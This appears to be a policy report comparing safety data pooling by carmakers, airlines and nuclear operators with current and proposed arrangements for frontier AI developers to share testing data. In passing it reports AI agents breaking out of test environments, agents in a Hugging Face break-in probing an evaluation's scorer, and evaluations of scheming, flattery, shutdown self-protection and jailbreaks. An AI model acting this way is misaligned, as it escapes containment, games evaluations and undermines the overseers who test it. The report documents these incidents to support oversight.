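The method could still inflate the estimate if cars that brake sharply by themselves get hit from behind more often. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) defends the method by citing comparisons based on the actual mileage of individual vehicles.

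### What the carmakers learned

| Study | Vehicles and crash records | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 million vehicles, 13 states | Automatic braking with a collision warning cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%, and a warning alone by 16% |
| January 2025 | 98 million vehicles, 16 states | Automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 49%: 46% in 2015–2017 models, 52% in 2021–2023 models |
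| November 2025 | Same vehicles and states | The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injury and 41.8% for fatal or serious ones |
| August 2026 | Same vehicles and states | Cars with automatic braking made up a larger share than expected of front-to-rear crashes involving older drivers, curved roads or wintry surfaces |

The pool's data showed that automatic braking prevents about half of these crashes, but other researchers had already found much the same with smaller samples. The pool helped more with rarer events. The 2022 study did not detect a benefit from systems that brake for pedestrians. With nearly three times as much data, the January 2025 study found that these systems reduced crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle by 9%. The confidence interval was wide, from 3% to 14%, but it excluded zero.

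The November estimate for fatal and serious crashes is based on only 1,064 crashes by cars with automatic braking. Split equally among nine carmakers, that would be about 118 each, too few for most of them to learn much from their own data.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) is the most useful of the studies for engineers, because it looks for conditions in which the systems may do badly. It analysed 495,253 rear-end crashes, but it shows only an association. The data cannot show whether a driver had switched the system off, and older drivers may differ from younger ones in ways unrelated to the brakes.

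Car buyers benefit less from the pool. The January 2025 study found that automatic braking worked less well on the road in models that had failed NHTSA's performance criteria, but it did not name the models. A carmaker that learns from its private benchmark that its automatic braking is worse than average can keep that to itself. Newer models might have improved without PARTS, since regulators and crash-test ratings also gave carmakers reasons to improve them.

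PARTS shows that rivals and their regulator can trust one custodian, MITRE. But most of what the carmakers hand over is fairly harmless, because a list of factory equipment does not reveal failures. Those appear in police reports, which only MITRE can link to the equipment lists. The 2021 plans that Kolly and colleagues presented included collecting data directly from vehicles, which would show much more about how a system behaved. In 2025 the members were still exploring the idea, and the August 2026 study again used equipment lists and police reports.

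Progress was also slow. The talks began in 2017, but the first major study did not appear until 2022.

### Pilots' reports to NASA

Aviation has two pooling programmes with similar names. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects written accounts from individuals. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) collects data from airlines, and MITRE runs it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the industry's regulator.

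The NASA system grew out of a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

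The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Many pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, took over the reports. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send in reports. NASA's analysts read each one, sometimes telephone the author for details, and then remove names and other identifying facts. They add many of the reports to a public database and send warnings about urgent hazards to the FAA and others who can fix them.

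NASA has received well over a million aviation safety reports. The FAA has agreed not to use them for enforcement unless they concern an accident or a crime, and someone who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it.

Safety reports sent to NASA are useful for identifying hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are, because nobody knows how many people saw the same problem and did not report it. NASA also has no authority to make anyone act on a warning.

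### The airlines' shared flight data

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program began in 2007. Airlines contribute data from flight recorders on ordinary flights, including speed, altitude and cockpit alarms, along with safety reports written by their employees. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adds radar tracks and other traffic records. The roughly 40 participating airlines operate nearly all US airline flights. Each airline can compare itself with the industry as a whole but cannot see a named competitor's data. The program's agreements bar the FAA from using the shared data to punish an airline or its crews.

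Flight records are closer to what AI developers would have to share. They can show that a crew came in too fast or ignored an alarm, yet airlines still hand them over. The arrangement seems to have worked well enough for others to copy it. In a release carried by Business Wire, a MITRE director presented ASIAS as the model for the carmakers' partnership and noted that MITRE had managed ASIAS for more than a decade.

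ASIAS analysts search the pooled data for patterns that appear at many airlines. They take any they find to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, where airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA agree on remedies. Airlines then change their training or procedures voluntarily, and the FAA makes the changes that are under its own control.

One early study examined terrain warnings, the alarms that sound when an aircraft gets too close to the ground. Warnings clustered on certain routes near San Francisco Bay, where crews from different airlines were following controllers' instructions. The pooled data pointed to the design of the routes, which the FAA could change. An airline looking only at its own flights might have blamed its pilots instead.

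The Commercial Aviation Safety Team reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) contributed little to that decline, because it started only near the end of the period. The earlier gains came largely from studying past accidents. Once accidents had become rare, the industry needed another way to find hazards, so it began pooling data from flights on which nothing had gone wrong.

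Aviation also shows that collecting safety data is not enough if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reviewed records from October 2021 to December 2024 and found 85 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The information existed before the crash, but the FAA had not moved the helicopter route. A custodian of pooled data therefore needs staff to search the records for hazards and a recipient who is required to respond to what they find.

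### The nuclear operators' institute

The US nuclear industry also learned from a missed warning. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. They corrected the mistake in time, but no one effectively passed on the lesson. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, operators made the same error, and part of the reactor core melted.

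U.S. nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company that operates a commercial reactor in the country belongs to it. Members report equipment failures and operating events to INPO, which circulates the lessons. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities inspects each plant, spending a couple of weeks watching the work and interviewing workers. INPO then gives the plant a detailed report and a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Neither INPO nor its members may publish the grades.

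The grades that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives nuclear plants still have consequences. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who wrote a history of INPO in the 1990s, describes annual meetings where chief executives learned one another's results. A poor grade embarrassed an executive in front of the people whose opinion he valued most. It could also raise his company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer, whose other owners would share the bill for an accident, takes the grades into account.

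Peer pressure can be slow. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the utility's board, which soon led to the departure of the utility's top executives.

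According to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and usually had none by the 2000s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators lost money on every shutdown.

Critics object that secrecy shields poor performers. Investors and people who live near a reactor cannot find out that industry peers consider it badly run. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, spent years in court seeking INPO reports that the regulator held, and lost in 1992. Confidentiality also doesn't guarantee that inspectors see everything. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through the lid of the reactor down to a thin steel liner. The damage had been developing for years, and neither INPO nor the regulator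 had caught it.

The nuclear industry defends the confidentiality of INPO's findings by arguing that operators would stop being candid if their admissions became public. It adds that the public does not depend on INPO, because the regulator stations its own inspectors at every plant and publishes its own assessments. This is a good defense for nuclear power, but it would be a poor one for an AI body whose confidential findings were the only thorough assessment.

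The example is also limited as evidence about rivals, because most nuclear utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost no customers by teaching one another how to run a reactor. AI developers, however, sell similar products to the same customers.

### The conditions for pooling, and what AI lacks

| Condition | Carmakers | Airlines | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
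| Many contributors | Nine in the 2025 studies | About 40 | Every US operator | Lacking: only a handful |
| Common record formats | VINs and standardised crash codes | Similar flight-recorder measurements | Shared performance measures | Lacking: tests differ |
| A regulator in the background | NHTSA | FAA | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mostly lacking: no US licensing of models |
| A harm that hurts every firm | Weak | Strong | Very strong | Probably present |
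| Evidence from outside the firm | Police reports | Radar and traffic records | Visiting inspection teams | Mostly lacking |

The small number of contributors may be less of an obstacle than it looks, since PARTS started with six carmakers, about the number of leading frontier AI developers. But each carmaker supplied records on millions of vehicles, which differed in design and crashed independently of one another. A developer may have hundreds of thousands of test runs on only a few models. Those runs can all share one fault, as the Irregular incidents showed, so more runs of the same model do not make up for having few models to compare.

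Carmakers also started without common data formats. MITRE had to build them company by company, with the members' help. A custodian for AI could build a common format for basic facts such as the model version, the tools available and whether the internet connection was open. The evaluation receipt that SC Media's writer proposed would identify a test run much as a VIN identifies a car. But a common format would not make scores from mismatched tests comparable.

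A regulator helps a joint safety body partly because firms would rather deal with the body than with the regulator. Pilots shared safety information with NASA because the alternative was the FAA, and nuclear operators accepted inspection by their peers knowing that the government could inspect them more harshly. A regulator can also act when a member ignores the body's advice. No US agency licenses frontier models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors, so a developer that rejected a joint body's advice would have less to fear.

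Shared harm is the condition that AI comes closest to meeting. After Three Mile Island, nuclear executives knew that one company's accident could close everybody's plants. A serious accident with one developer's model would probably bring restrictions on the others. Carmakers share data without much of this incentive, since a rear-end crash by a Ford does little damage to Toyota's reputation. They may have joined because the government paid, the data was not very sensitive, and they wanted to know how their brakes compared. A joint body for AI developers could also start with government funding, less sensitive data and comparisons between members, and ask for run records later.

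Outside evidence will be harder to get for AI, since nobody records a developer's tests the way police record crashes or radar tracks flights. INPO had a similar problem with activity inside nuclear plants and solved it by sending people in to observe.

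## What AI developers already share with each other and with outside testers

The leading AI developers exchange some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, and several let outsiders test unreleased models or read internal records. So far, the developers seem to have mostly sent each other warnings about attacks on their models. More revealing records, such as what a model wrote during a failed test, go to evaluators who deal with each developer separately.

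### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 all six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta, signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what firms could share and under what legal protection. They also tried sharing material that members were publishing anyway. For example, when Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

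The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and ways to corrupt a model's training data
- threats, such as signs that a particular group is trying to gain access to a model or tamper with it
- "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in hacking, biological weapons or acting without human control.

Only some of this shared information is testing data. Vulnerabilities include safeguard failures, and information about capabilities of concern could include test scores and methods. Companies usually find threats through their security work. Accidents during testing have no category of their own, though a model that broke out of its test environment might count as showing a capability of concern.

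Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing evaluations and preparing for incidents. Developers may also generate training data to fix a known safety gap. These limits are hard to enforce because an engineer who reads how a rival drew out a model's hidden abilities cannot forget the technique when she returns to improving her own company's product.

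In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* listed security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols among the things members had shared under the agreement. The Forum also used the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and to build related test datasets. This is the closest it has come to analysing members' contributions together. In its May brief, the Forum claims "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gives no count of items shared and no example of a fix, so outsiders have only its word that the exchange works.

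Companies seem to share more readily when the danger comes from outside. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies using the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on a stronger model's answers without permission. All three companies lose if it succeeds, and they can report it without admitting a mistake.

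Test accidents are more embarrassing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all signed the agreement more than a year before the Irregular incidents became known, yet OpenAI learned of its own breach from the contractor. The Forum may have passed on warnings privately, but the agreement was voluntary, so nobody was obliged to send any.

The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch" (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The legal groundwork alone took about a year, which supports his argument, but he also runs one of the existing channels. The Forum plans to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership and to explore sharing with governments.

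### Rivals testing each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They accessed the models through an API, the connection that customers' software uses to send requests. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that they wouldn't block dangerous test questions. Both published their findings on 27 August 2025.

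| | Anthropic testing OpenAI | OpenAI testing Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Flattering users, helping with misuse, protecting itself from shutdown, undermining oversight | Obeying a developer's instructions over a user's, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming |
| Main findings | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 flattered users to some degree. | Claude models handled conflicting instructions well but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. They declined up to 70% of questions in the tests for invented facts. |

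The companies showed that rivals can publish unflattering findings about each other and remain willing to cooperate. How their models compare depends heavily on what a tester counts as a failure. The Claude models invented fewer facts partly because they often declined to answer, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more wrong. A body ranking the models would first have to decide how bad an unhelpful refusal is compared with a confident mistake.

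Each company had developed its tests largely while studying its own models, so the two sets of results were not exactly comparable. The models were also already on sale, and OpenAI released GPT-5 before the findings came out. Neither company had to hand over the internal records of its earlier tests, and no third party pooled the results.

The companies' trust in each other was limited even then. At the start of August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing its staff of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety evaluation. A company can evidently keep allowing safety evaluation during a commercial dispute, but it helps if someone has separated safety access from commercial access in advance.

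A year later, the two companies were negotiating a legally binding cross-testing agreement that would again give each API access to the other's commercial models, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. They had not completed it by 22 September, and its terms may have changed since.

The proposed ban on retaining each other's data would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also stop a tester from rechecking the evidence. A rival that had deleted the records of the Irregular incidents in July, for example, could not have found the mistake that Anthropic corrected in September. The ban might also need to apply to the model's owner, whose servers receive every question the tester sends. If the owner kept those questions and trained on them, the test would lose much of its value.

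Testers would also get access to commercial models late in development, rather than during training, when developers could most easily change the design in response to a warning.

### Government testing before release

Governments get earlier access. On 5 May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share unreleased models with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, which focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements about two years earlier, so five competing developers have now agreed to let one federal centre test their models. By May, CAISI had reportedly completed dozens of evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

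Under these agreements, a developer gives government staff access to a model so they can run their own tests. CAISI keeps the results it produces and can tell the developer about problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that CAISI's testers found two security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also gave the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, unreleased versions of its safeguards and variants of its models with some protections removed. Developers will apparently hand over very sensitive material if a government body holds it and they get something useful back.

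A government tester can also compare competitors' models. In December 2024 the US and British institutes published their test results for OpenAI's o1 alongside results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures were easier to compare than scores each developer had produced itself, because the same testers had examined both companies' models.

CAISI is probably the closest the industry has to a neutral custodian, but its agreements centre on access to models. A developer could satisfy them without disclosing a failure in its own tests, and a government tester running a different scenario might never see that failure. Developers also have no say in running CAISI, which answers to one government. People in the industry doubt that it has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early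 2027* (2026). Some of those doubts come from people planning a new body that might do similar work, so they have a stake in the question.

### Evaluators who read internal records

Private evaluators have had more access to developers' own files. OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. They used their own methods, and their results supplemented the company's.

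METR's investigation after the Hugging Face break-in was different because an outsider had to reconstruct past events inside a developer's systems. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR examined how OpenAI's agents had acted together and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could have seen what the agents took, but the evidence of why they took it was mostly in OpenAI's records of what the agents wrote to themselves and one another.

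Such an investigator can check a company's explanation against the evidence, but it depends on the company for that evidence and cannot easily tell whether a relevant file is missing.

OpenAI later made the access more regular. After the White House accord of September 2026, in which six US companies promised outside assessments of their safety controls, it signed agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

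| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while they are training |

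Depending on the task, the evaluators may see source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and may question the engineers. Apollo will also get records of flagged behaviour and of interventions. This information is much closer to full testing data than anything rivals are known to share through the Forum.

OpenAI says reports will follow, and Goodfire plans to publish its findings, although its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. A company has good reasons to check for secrets, but readers cannot tell from the finished text what the company removed.

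METR has also received transcripts from Anthropic, so one outside organisation has worked with the internal records of two rivals. It does so under separate arrangements, which presumably do not let it combine the records. Its analysts may still learn from one company what to look for at the next. This learning is useful but informal, and it depends on what each analyst remembers and feels free to use.

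According to a report by the Frontier Model Forum, few evaluators can do this work rigorously and securely, and the Forum's members have different aims for outside assessments. The White House accord does not settle common methods either. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord is not legally binding, names no auditors and leaves open what they should test. Their reports go to a committee of each company's own board, so a rival with the same weakness might never hear of it. The signatories did agree to meet regularly about standards and best practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

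Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, have made a second set of promises in the Paris call for AI safety and security, agreeing to permit some independent testing and provide early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed and enforcement was unclear, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing still took place inside the companies.

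### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

SAFA would be a standing body for some of this work. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on the idea. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the group aimed to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

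According to 李's Chinese account of that report in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors.

SAFA could do most of this without holding any developer's data. For example, it could write a rule about incident reports and have developers send the reports to someone else. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also run tests itself. Some members wanted SAFA to add to CAISI's tests because they doubted that CAISI could keep up, but the group had not settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If SAFA did run tests, it would build up results on several rivals' unreleased models. It would need computing power and staff to run the tests, and security to protect the results.

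The three companies used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms, as their model. The comparison leaves out that FINRA's power comes from federal law, which requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees FINRA's rules and can review its penalties. A broker that FINRA expels generally cannot stay in that business, whereas an AI developer that left a private SAFA could keep selling its models.

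The companies first wanted federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes the order's failure to a lack of support inside the Trump administration. 李 points to public opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, which may have contributed to that lack of support. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

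Stan also notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remained unspecified. Its members could write penalties into a contract, but SAFA might be largely advisory unless a law backed it or customers and insurers insisted on membership.

By late September the working group was discussing candidates for chief executive and scientific adviser but had not contacted everyone on its list. It did not expect the first evaluations to cover Meta. The body does not seem to have launched by late November. A person who had been involved with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that such a body would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution.

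### Proposals for sharing incidents

A less prominent proposal comes closer to an advisory joint body. On 4 August 2026, members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes a draft under which organisations would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. Analysts would study the reports together and publish guidance that others could adopt, and no single vendor could control the findings.

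The reviews would cover models, the environments they run in, and suppliers. That scope would have included the open internet connection at Irregular. According to the draft, a failed attempt can be as informative as a breach. If an agent probes the edge of its test environment and fails to get out, its developer has little reason to publish that, but another developer might want to check whether its own agent would succeed.

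SAFE was still a draft when its backers announced it, and they were inviting others to help write the rules. Its broad membership could make frontier developers cautious, because a channel with more than a hundred participants offers more chances for a leak. The organisers would have to limit raw reports to a smaller group than the one that receives the guidance.

After a meeting hosted by the leaders of Norway and Finland in October 2026, Singapore's prime minister suggested a similar effort among governments, in which interested countries would pilot secure ways to share information about AI incidents and near misses. The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* adds that the United States and China had not signed the statement behind the meeting. A pilot without the United States would need another way to get American developers'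 records.

### How close any of these comes to a pool

| Arrangement | Status | Who holds the data | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum agreement | Running since March 2025 | Members receive one another's warnings | General descriptions |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise | Finished in August 2025 | Each company held its results on the other's models | Detailed findings |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-testing | Under negotiation in September 2026 | Neither would keep the other's data | Not settled |
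| CAISI agreements | Running, with five developers | CAISI holds its own test results | Occasional reports |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators | First stage agreed | Each evaluator sees one developer's records for its task | Reports promised |
| SAFA | Planned | Undecided | Undecided |
| SAFE | Draft | A new exchange would receive confidential reports | Guidance, and perhaps reusable tests |

No working arrangement is a standing body that pools several rivals' testing data. CAISI tests many rivals' models but has no general right to see their internal failures. The evaluators at OpenAI can see internal failures, but only that company's. The Forum was founded by rival developers who have a legal agreement with each other, and it exchanges selected warnings.

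Developers have nevertheless accepted, in separate arrangements, most of what a pool would require. They have let a competitor test their products and publish the results, given governments access to unreleased models, and opened sensitive records to outsiders. They have not yet let one outsider combine such records from several companies. It is unclear whether they would refuse, because no public account describes anyone making them a concrete offer. One fairly easy way to find out would be to ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether METR, which both already use, could compare a small, agreed set of their incident records.

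## Setting the body's mandate, legal form and way of giving advice

A standing body needs a written mandate, a rule on who may start an inquiry, a legal form, and a procedure that makes its advice hard to ignore. A short contract could be enough if two developers only wanted to compare a few incident records. The founders should agree on the mandate first, because the right legal form depends on what the body will hold.

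The Global Partnership on AI, an expert body led by Canada and France, launched in 2020 with 15 member countries but never had a clear mandate. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the partnership's experts expected to recommend policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that it supply only practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little of use. In 2024 the partnership merged with the AI policy work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

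### What the body should cover

The narrowest mandate would cover only incidents and near misses. Members would probably accept it soonest, but the body would hear only about failures that a member had already noticed. Anthropic's first search of its files missed its January breach, so the company could not have reported the breach at that point.

Test results could give the body earlier warning of dangerous behavior. For example, if three members' new models all began attacking forbidden targets in simulations, the body could see the pattern before a model attacked a real company. But members' scores rarely measure the same thing, and readers would soon use them to rank developers. Knowing the test methods would help the body judge which scores are comparable, though developers will be reluctant to share them.

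The body could sensibly start by sharing incidents and near misses, plus the methods and settings of the tests in which they happened. Members could add test results once they have all run at least one common test. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends this kind of rough beginning, comparing early safety commitments to a minimum viable product, which a company releases unfinished and improves with use. He suggests that critics look less at the rigour of the first version and more at how often a company revises it and whether it resolves its open questions. The founders could list their open questions in the mandate and fix a date for revising it, perhaps a year after launch. Without a date, a narrow scope can last. The carmakers' partnership, for example, was still only exploring the use of data from vehicles seven years after it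 began.

The mandate should apply to companies rather than to named models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) recommends this for regulation because developers update their models almost weekly and any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date. A company-level mandate would also cover models used only internally, which a mandate limited to released products would miss. In the Hugging Face break-in, about 95% of the roughly 1,200 agents ran an internal OpenAI research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

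Release dates and the pace of development should stay outside the mandate. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement among rivals to slow development as an illegal restriction of output. The body could tell members that a safeguard does not work, but each member would decide alone when to release its model. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly.

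### Who may start an inquiry

| Who may start one | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| All members together | Everyone has agreed to cooperate | Any member can block it |
| Any one member | Nobody needs a rival's permission | A member may use it to embarrass a rival or look for its secrets |
| A government | Someone can act when all members would rather stay quiet | Members may report less if officials choose the targets |
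| The body's own staff | They can follow patterns that no single member sees | They may expand their own role |

A unanimity rule lets a member block an inquiry into its own faults. Suppose one of five members has a serious fault in its test environment and the other four want an inquiry. That member can refuse, or agree only if the others narrow the question until it no longer covers the fault. If the vote is secret, outsiders will not learn that anyone refused. Over time, the body would investigate only questions that worried none of its members.

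Something similar happened at the International Joint Commission. Its treaty lets either the US or Canadian government refer an issue to the commission on its own, but by custom the two act together. Selenium, a toxic pollutant, flows from coal mines in British Columbia's Elk Valley into Montana. The Ktunaxa, an Indigenous nation whose territory spans the border, began calling for a reference on the pollution in 2012. The US government publicly supported one in 2022, but Canada, where the mines are, did not agree until 2024.

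Barring the member under scrutiny from voting would help only if the other members knew who it was. In the Irregular case, nobody could have said before an inquiry which developers were affected. All four had breaches, so excluding every affected member would have left nobody to vote.

The staff therefore need the right to start inquiries themselves. Any member could also request one if it handed over its own records on the same question, which would discourage requests meant only to expose a rival. A government could also request an inquiry and would receive a public answer, but the body's director would decide whether to open one. To limit the staff's power, a large majority of members could stop an inquiry if they published their reasons.

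### Choosing a legal form

| Form | Independence | Speed | Legal protection | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract among developers | Low: members can rewrite it | About a year, judging by the Frontier Model Forum | Only what the contract promises | Low: members can leave |
| Non-profit company | Moderate, with outside directors | About the same | It can own data and enforce contracts, but courts can demand its records | Moderate, if it has its own money |
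| Unit in a government institute | High from developers, low from politicians | Fast if the institute already has the authority | Some protection for trade secrets | Depends on the government of the day |
| Body recognised by statute | High if the law requires it | Usually years | Can be strong: a law can keep reports out of lawsuits | High |
| Body created by treaty | High from any one country | Years or decades | Can be strong, after countries pass their own laws | Highest |

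A contract is enough for exchanging warnings, but the body would need a legal form such as a non-profit company to employ analysts or own a database. The company's independence would depend on who can appoint and dismiss its directors, and people with the right expertise often have ties to the industry. According to 李, Paul Christiano was a candidate for scientific adviser to SAFA. He sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Such ties need not bias anyone's judgement, but members would want rules on when an adviser must step aside.

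A government institute already has staff, secure computers and contacts with developers. However, anyone can request a US agency's records, and to withhold them the agency must show that an exemption applies, such as the one for trade secrets. Political priorities also change. The US centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in 2025 the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

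Housing the body in an existing organisation does not settle who controls it. The OECD housed the Global Partnership's secretariat, but centres in Montreal and Paris ran the expert work, and other countries felt that the two founders were in control. Brookings nevertheless recommends adapting an existing organisation over building a new one. For AI testing data, the host could be a non-profit such as MITRE, which already holds records from competing carmakers and competing airlines.

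Legislation can give members protections that they cannot create by agreement. Under a US law of 2005, hospitals can send reports of medical errors to patient safety organisations, which analyse them and give advice but cannot punish anyone. The law keeps most of this material out of lawsuits, although courts can still see a patient's ordinary medical records. Ball proposes a stronger incentive for AI developers. Developers that chose to meet the standards of a government-authorised private body would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Under his proposal, several such bodies would compete. Competition may suit certification, but it would split an already small pool of incident data.

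A treaty would last longest, but governments would have to negotiate it, and developers could not be parties to it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects international institutions for AI to take years or decades to build, although governments could do so in small steps.

A non-profit company with a detailed membership contract looks like the best legal form for a body meant to start soon. Its founders could write the rules on independence and data use so that a legislature could later recognise the company without restructuring it.

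### Whether California's laws provide a footing

Two California laws from September 2026 already appear to offer recognition. SB 813 creates a category of "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes that law in a press release as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January.

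Neither law would support a joint body for some time. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating these organisations. The register need not open until January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Investigating an incident to learn from it would not normally count as such an audit.

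The independence rules fit poorly too. Under SB 813, the agency must consider whether an organisation has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. A body whose members choose its directors would struggle to show that, though contractual safeguards might help. AB 1405 bars auditors from assigning anyone to a company's audit who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that company within the past 12 months. This would restrict a joint body that borrowed engineers from its members and also sold audits. Auditors must also keep their supporting documents for ten years, while OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a ban on keeping each other's data.

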